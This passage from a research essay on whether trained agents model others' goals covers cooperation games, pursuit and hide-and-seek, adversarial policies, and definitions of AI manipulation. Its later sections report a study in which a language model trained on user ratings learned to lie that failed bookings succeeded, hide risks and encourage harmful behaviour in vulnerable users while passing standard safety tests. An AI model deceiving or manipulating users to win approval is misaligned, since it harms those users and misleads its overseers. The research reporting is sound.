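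More recent work has made agents better at cooperating with strangers. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a single partner across an enormous variety of generated tasks. The agents cooperated with people better than agents trained by competing methods did. Jha and colleagues suggest that variety encourages agents to learn general norms of cooperation. Such norms could include keeping out of a partner's way, which helps whatever the partner's goal is.

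*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents*, the 2025 study of Overcooked, is more relevant to identifying a partner who cannot help. Networks trained with many different partners learned to represent how good each partner was at parts of the task, without any extra training objective. This happened when the networks could influence what their partner did by controlling how the work was divided. The result isn't evidence that they also represented what their partners wanted. Some methods from 2026 add information about intentions directly. For example, *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses a network trained on intention labels.

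In one of the games that Papoudakis and colleagues used to test LIAM, an agent can fail either because its partner will not help or because its partner cannot. Two agents collect food on a 20 by 20 grid. Each agent and each piece of food has a level, and the agents can pick up a piece only if their combined levels are at least as high as the level of the food. If an agent tries to pick up a level-4 piece and nothing happens, its partner may have gone after other food, or may be helping but have too low a level. Waiting for the partner makes sense only in the first case, and only if their combined levels are at least 4.

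The policies in this study could do well without representing why a partner did not help. Papoudakis and colleagues note that each partner can be treated as a separate task that the policy learns to adapt to. Since the tests included no unfamiliar partners, a network could learn to recognise a partner from its first few moves and repeat what had worked with it before.

Replacing a familiar partner with a stranger shows whether a policy depends on the conventions it learned in training. But a policy may succeed with a stranger only because it has learned rules for many kinds of partner. It is more informative to keep the familiar partner and change how it can reach its goal. Suppose a partner in Overcooked always makes onion soup and takes onions from a crate on the left. The experimenter empties that crate and puts a full one at the far end of a narrow passage, beyond a crate of tomatoes.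 A policy that has learned the partner's habits should predict that the partner will go left as usual, and one that assumes partners take the nearest ingredient should predict a stop at the tomatoes. A policy with a goal model should predict that the partner will go all the way to the onions, and should clear the whole passage before the partner sets off.

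## Evasion and manipulation with and without a model of the other's goals

Animals and networks can chase and escape very well by simpler means than modeling an opponent's goals. One might expect these tasks to require a goal model even more than cooperation does, because a partner's goal matters most when something forces the partner off its usual route, and opponents leave their usual routes all the time.

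### Intercepting prey

Dragonflies that hunt from a perch catch 83% to 97% of their prey, according to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*. They head for the place where the prey will be instead of following it. This looks like planning, but a feedback rule that engineers call *proportional navigation* produces similar paths:

turning rate = N × rate at which the line from pursuer to prey rotates,

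where N is a fixed number. If that line rotates to the left by 10 degrees per second and N is 3, the pursuer turns left by 30 degrees per second. When the line stops rotating while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course. The pursuer never has to work out where they will meet. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species*, found that this rule explains how robber flies and killer flies catch their targets. Dragonfly paths fit it too, though they fit several other steering rules equally well. Hunting fish seem to do something more elaborate. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* proposes that they make separate short-term forecasts of the prey's motion and their own.

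In a chasing game played with a joystick, macaques aimed for where the prey would be about three quarters of a second later. Their paths fitted a forecast based on the prey's position, velocity and acceleration. The game made the prey flee from the monkey and avoid walls, but forecasts that included this behavior fitted the paths of the two best-trained monkeys less well. They apparently used a motion model even though the prey was obviously fleeing.

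Yoo, Tu and Hayden (2021), in *Multicentric tracking of multiple agents by anterior cingulate cortex*, recorded neurons in two macaques as the monkeys played a version of the prey-chasing game that sometimes included a predator. About two thirds of the neurons responded to the prey's position and 59% to the predator's, and some also responded to speed. Position and speed are the quantities a motion model needs. The monkeys did have to chase prey and avoid predators, but prey were squares and predators were triangles, so a rule about shapes would have been enough.

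People sometimes predict an opponent's motion better than extrapolation would. In *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior*, human pursuers sometimes changed direction before they could have seen the opponent turn, and even when it didn't turn. They may have inferred the opponent's goal or learned when it usually turned.

A network can learn to anticipate a target's turns from the target's habitual routes alone. Redman, Dinc and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive pursuit emerges in high-dimensional recurrent neural networks*, used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to train recurrent networks to finish as close as possible to a moving target. In three quarters of the trials the target wandered, and in the rest it crossed a one-metre arena by one of a few stereotyped routes. On the stereotyped routes, the networks typically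 finished 1.8 cm from the target, compared with 7.7 cm for a pursuer that moved at the same speed but always headed for the target's current position. On the wandering paths, the corresponding distances were 5.4 cm and 6.2 cm. Networks trained without the stereotyped routes took fewer shortcuts on them.

Those targets always took the same kind of route, and nothing ever blocked it. An experimenter could test whether a pursuer has a goal model by adapting the test with the emptied onion crate, blocking the burrow that the prey always runs to and opening another. Only a pursuer with a goal model should head for the new burrow.

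### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of evasion by trained policies comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), in which teams of one to three hiders played against teams of one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 at each step when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and neither team earned rewards. Players could lock objects in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

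The teams went through six strategies, each a response to the one before. The hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million games. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps after another 75 million, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away after 10 million more. The researchers expected that to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers had discovered that they could climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride the box to the shelter.

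The table gives, for each strategy, a behaviour rule that would also produce it.

| Strategy | A behaviour rule that would also produce it |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away | Move away from any seeker in view |
| Hiders build a shelter | Push boxes together around you and lock them |
| Seekers climb in | Push a ramp against whatever blocks the way |
| Hiders remove the ramps | Drag ramps to the edge and lock them before building |
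| Seekers ride on boxes | If the ramps are locked, bring a box to one and climb on |
| Hiders lock every box | Lock the spare boxes before building |

None of these rules includes anything the other team wants. The hiders also did much of their building and locking while the seekers stood still, before these seekers had done anything that could reveal a goal. A moving lamp, like the one in the feeding test, would have given the hiders the same reason to build shelters.

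The hiders took 10 million games to learn to lock the ramps away, which suggests gradual trial and error and is weak evidence that they had no model of the seekers' goals. A player who knew that the seekers wanted to see inside, and had just watched them use a ramp, might have thought of removing the ramps much sooner. However, the hiders also had to learn to move the ramps and still finish their shelter in time.

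Baker and colleagues tested what the policies had learned by giving them five new tasks, including remembering a starting position and counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall. Policies with hide-and-seek experience did slightly better than both comparison groups on three tasks. On the counting task, they did slightly worse than policies trained only to explore. None of the tasks tested what a policy represented about other players.

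### Winning by making the opponent fall

A policy can also beat an opponent by finding inputs that make the opponent malfunction. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied games between simulated humanoid robots, including one in which a runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. The researchers froze a runner that had trained extensively against earlier versions of its opponent, then trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% as many steps as the runner had trained.

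The new blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1%, so the new blocker's strangeness alone does not explain its wins.

Gleave and colleagues then replaced the blocker's real position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. Against ordinary blockers, the runner then lost 78% of games instead of 47%. But it won 99% against the new blocker, which suggests that this blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw, and hardly at all by physically getting in its way.

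This could also be true of a clever human opponent, since a feint doesn't work on someone who can't see it. But the victims make their mistakes for different reasons. When a footballer leans left and then goes right, the deception uses the defender's goal, because moving left would be the correct response if the footballer were really going left. A robot lying on the ground doesn't make falling over a sensible way for the runner to reach the finishing line. The activations in the runner's network were also very unlike those in ordinary games, which fits a malfunction better than a reasonable mistake.

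The way the blocker trained points in the same direction. Because the runner's weights never changed, Gleave and colleagues could treat the game as a problem for a single player:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from the runner's policy in state s.

Here T gives the probabilities of the next state when the blocker takes action a and the runner takes action v. In T′, the runner's reactions are part of how the world responds to the blocker, just as gravity is. The blocker could succeed by learning which positions were followed by a fall. Its network might still have represented the finishing line as the runner's goal, but its behaviour did not require that.

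Retraining the runner against this blocker reduced the blocker's win rate to about 10%. A new blocker trained against the improved runner then won by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over it, just as the runner would have tripped over a stationary object there.

### What newer opponent models learn

Some recent policies have components that learn about opponents directly. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that what counts as an opponent's "intent" should depend on the task. In rock-paper-scissors, only the next move matters, while a chess player has to think about later positions. Their system, MIX, contains four small networks that learn to predict, respectively, the opponent's action, what the opponent observes, a future state of the game, and the policy's own future reward. Another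 component learns how much weight to give each network.

MIX generally matched or beat methods with a fixed prediction target in simplified poker, a predator–prey game, a food-collecting game and football. No single target was the most useful in all four games. The network that predicted the policy's own reward had the most influence in two of them. In poker, where it helps to infer a hidden card, the networks that predicted observations and future states mattered more.

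These results are informative about how to win, but "intent" here covers much more than goals. A network that predicts only its own policy's reward can be a pure behaviour rule. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also found that a linear classifier could identify MIX's opponent from the network's internal numbers, and did so better than with an untrained network of the same design, so training had made opponents easier to recognise. But the opponents in their tests played differently, so MIX could have recognised them by their style without knowing their goals.

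### Changing what the pursuer wants

A test of the disc should change the pursuer's goal but keep its past movement the same. In the feeding contest, the experimenter mostly varied what the rival had seen, but here the triangle sees the whole floor throughout.

The disc starts at the west end of the floor and has to carry a coloured square home to the east end. It can take a north passage, a south passage of equal length, or a long tunnel that is too narrow for triangles. The triangle waits in a chamber between the two passages, with a door onto each. Triangles can't enter the disc's home either, so they can get from one passage to the other only through the chamber or around the west end.

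1. Keep the disc in a pen where it can watch but earn nothing. Eight times, the triangle leaves by the north door and takes a square lying just outside. In half of the games this square is green, and a yellow one lies equally close to the south door. In the other half, the colours are swapped. The triangle makes exactly the same movements in both.
2. Return the triangle to its chamber and clear the floor. Give the disc a green square to carry, and put a yellow one in the middle of the south passage.
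3. Let the disc choose a route. Reaching home earns 1 point through a passage and 0.6 through the tunnel, and meeting the triangle earns nothing. The disc should therefore use a passage only if its chance of meeting the triangle there is below 40%. End the game when it has entered a route, before the triangle moves.
4. Repeat the games in which the triangle took yellow, but lock the south door before the disc chooses. The triangle can now reach the yellow square only by leaving through the north door and going around the west end.

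A triangle that collects green will come after the disc whichever passage the disc takes, so the tunnel is best. A triangle that collects yellow will go to the south passage, which leaves the north one free. If the south door is locked, this triangle has to use the north passage first, and the disc can get home through the south passage before the triangle catches up.

| How the disc predicts the triangle | It took green | It took yellow | It took yellow, south door locked |
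|---|---|---|---|
| Motion model: it stays where it is | Either passage | Either passage | Either passage |
| Behaviour rule: it uses the same door as before | South | South | South |
| Behaviour rule: triangles come after the disc | Tunnel | Tunnel | Tunnel |
| Behaviour rule: it uses the door nearest its colour | Tunnel | North | North |
| Goal model | Tunnel | North | South |

Training has to keep what the disc learns about triangles' goals separate from its experience of being chased. In the game with mats, the disc can learn that triangles stick to one colour, walk around locked doors, and follow a scripted runner that carries their colour. In training chases, it should never find out beforehand which colour the triangle collects. If half of the triangles in those chases come after the disc, the tunnel is its best choice. A disc that can't combine the two kinds of experience will probably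 take the tunnel in the test as well.

The experimenter should also swap the colours in half of the tests, so that green doesn't signal danger by itself. In the matched control, a crate on a track makes the eight trips through the north door. The disc should then take the south passage every time, whatever colour the square was.

### What counts as manipulation

An evader tries to keep away from another actor, while a manipulator tries to change what the other does. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation by four features, without settling on one definition:

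- *Incentive*: influencing the person increases the system's reward in training.
- *Intent*: the system influences the person systematically, as a means to some result, and not by accident.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves the person worse off.

Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion in being covert. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead emphasises that manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make judgments, while persuasion can work through reasons they can consciously evaluate. Manipulation doesn't require lying, since someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can talk about real plane crashes. Whether it has to be harmful is disputed.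 For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by relying on people's inertia.

None of the four features requires the system to represent what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues say that they attribute intent to a system without claiming anything about whether it has a theory of mind. Incentives depend on cause and effect. If an action changes a user's mood, and the mood changes the rating the system receives, the system has an incentive to influence moods. It may never learn to do so, and if it does, it may represent only which actions led to higher ratings.

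### Language models that learned whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show how this can happen. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to produce more responses that users rated thumbs-up and fewer that users rated thumbs-down. Other language models played the users in 28 kinds of situation, which fell into four groups: therapy-like conversations, booking a ticket, advice about a risky choice, and political questions.

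The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well except in some conversations about risky choices. Within a few rounds of further training, it learned harmful ways to earn higher ratings. When the booking tool failed, users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure about a risky choice, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because in the simulation, users who made that choice had a good experience and then gave better ratings.

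In the therapy conversations, the researchers also made only some users susceptible. These users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and their descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to treat the rest appropriately. It gave different answers to two users who differed only in the described trait.

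The rarity of susceptible users gives little protection, because a policy still earns more by targeting them, however few there are. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down −1, and a fraction s of users reward encouragement and punish good advice, while the rest do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 1 − 2s, which is 0.96 if s is 2%. Giving each user what they reward earns 1, so targeting adds 2s to the average. This gain shrinks as susceptible users become rarer, but the difference in each conversation with one of them is still 2 points.

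Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce it, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. It stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but that model then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no change in the model that targeted 2% of users. Adding the safety examples improved scores on such tests, although the harmful behaviour remained.

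Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no real users and that some of its simulated users behaved unrealistically. They got similar results with larger models from another family. They also point to a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, how manipulation by AI systems shows itself is still an open question.

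The experiments don't show whether the model represented what users wanted. A learned rule that encouragement earns a thumbs-up when the description suggests dependence would be enough to explain its behaviour. When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before answering, it often justified manipulating users as being for their own good. These justifications are weak evidence that it modelled users' interests, because such reasoning doesn't reliably reflect how a model reaches its answer, and training had also distorted it towards justifying whatever had earned reward.

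The changed-pursuer test could be adapted here. The experimenter would keep the signs of dependence but change what the user wants, for example by having them ask for help resisting a temptation. A model that follows a rule about dependence should still encourage the harmful behaviour, while one that predicts ratings from what the user wants should support the decision to resist. The second model would be better for this user, but it might exploit other users just as readily.

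### Would a goal model make manipulation more general?

There is a plausible argument that it would:

1. To influence someone reliably, a system needs to act in ways that lead to the response it is after.
2. A behaviour rule gives the right action only in situations similar to those in which the system learned it.
3. A goal model also predicts what people will do in new situations, from what they want and the options they have.
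4. A system that uses these predictions to choose its actions can therefore influence people in situations where it has never been rewarded for doing so.

For example, suppose the disc needs the triangle to leave the corridor and can push squares. In training, the corridor emptied after the disc pushed a green square into the alcove. If the disc learned only this rule, it will fail when the triangle collects yellow squares instead, or when glass seals off the alcove. A disc that models the triangle's goal should use a yellow square in the first case and, in the second, put the green square somewhere the triangle can reach.

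The first premise is hard to dispute, as long as it doesn't require the system to predict anything. The second depends on how varied the training was. A system that has interacted with millions of people may rarely encounter a really new situation, and a rule such as "agree with the user" works almost anywhere. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in some situations often carried over to others, and a broad rule of this kind could explain that.

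The third premise is only sometimes true of people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that leads viewers into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent so much time on it. A goal model that assumes people pursue their goals efficiently would predict that bored viewers stop. A rule learned from viewing records would predict that they continue, so it would be better for exploiting this weakness. Goal models help most when people act purposefully in unfamiliar circumstances.

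The fourth premise requires the system to act on its goal model. The language models that Sobotka and colleagues studied often failed to act on information about an opponent that was present in their activations. A system could therefore understand people's goals quite well and still make little use of that understanding to influence them.

The main objection is that a system trained on reward can learn to influence people without ever representing them as agents. A recommender system may learn that posts with certain features get more clicks, without representing that these posts make people angry or that people want anything. Carroll and colleagues think this may partly explain why angry posts and clickbait have spread on social media, although they note other possible causes. The blocker that lay on the ground is a more extreme case, because its influence over the runner was almost complete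 and did not depend on anything the runner wanted.

A system can manipulate people without modeling their goals, as the objection states. This is compatible with the argument, which is only that a goal model lets a system manipulate people in a wider range of situations. The absence of a goal model is therefore not evidence that a system is safe, because the system may still have learned very effective ways to influence people in the situations it meets most often. A system could also learn to evade human oversight, whether or not it represents what its overseers want.

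Finding a goal model is not evidence of danger either, because a system needs one to be helpful in unfamiliar situations. The disc, for example, needed one to tell a willing partner behind a locked door from one that preferred to go elsewhere. An assistant that models why a user wants to be in New York on Friday can suggest a train when the flight booking fails, or it can use the same model to make up a reason why Friday is a bad day to travel. Which it does depends on what its training rewarded. If the reward was a thumbs-up from a user who couldn't see the failed booking, the made-up reason may well have been rewarded more.
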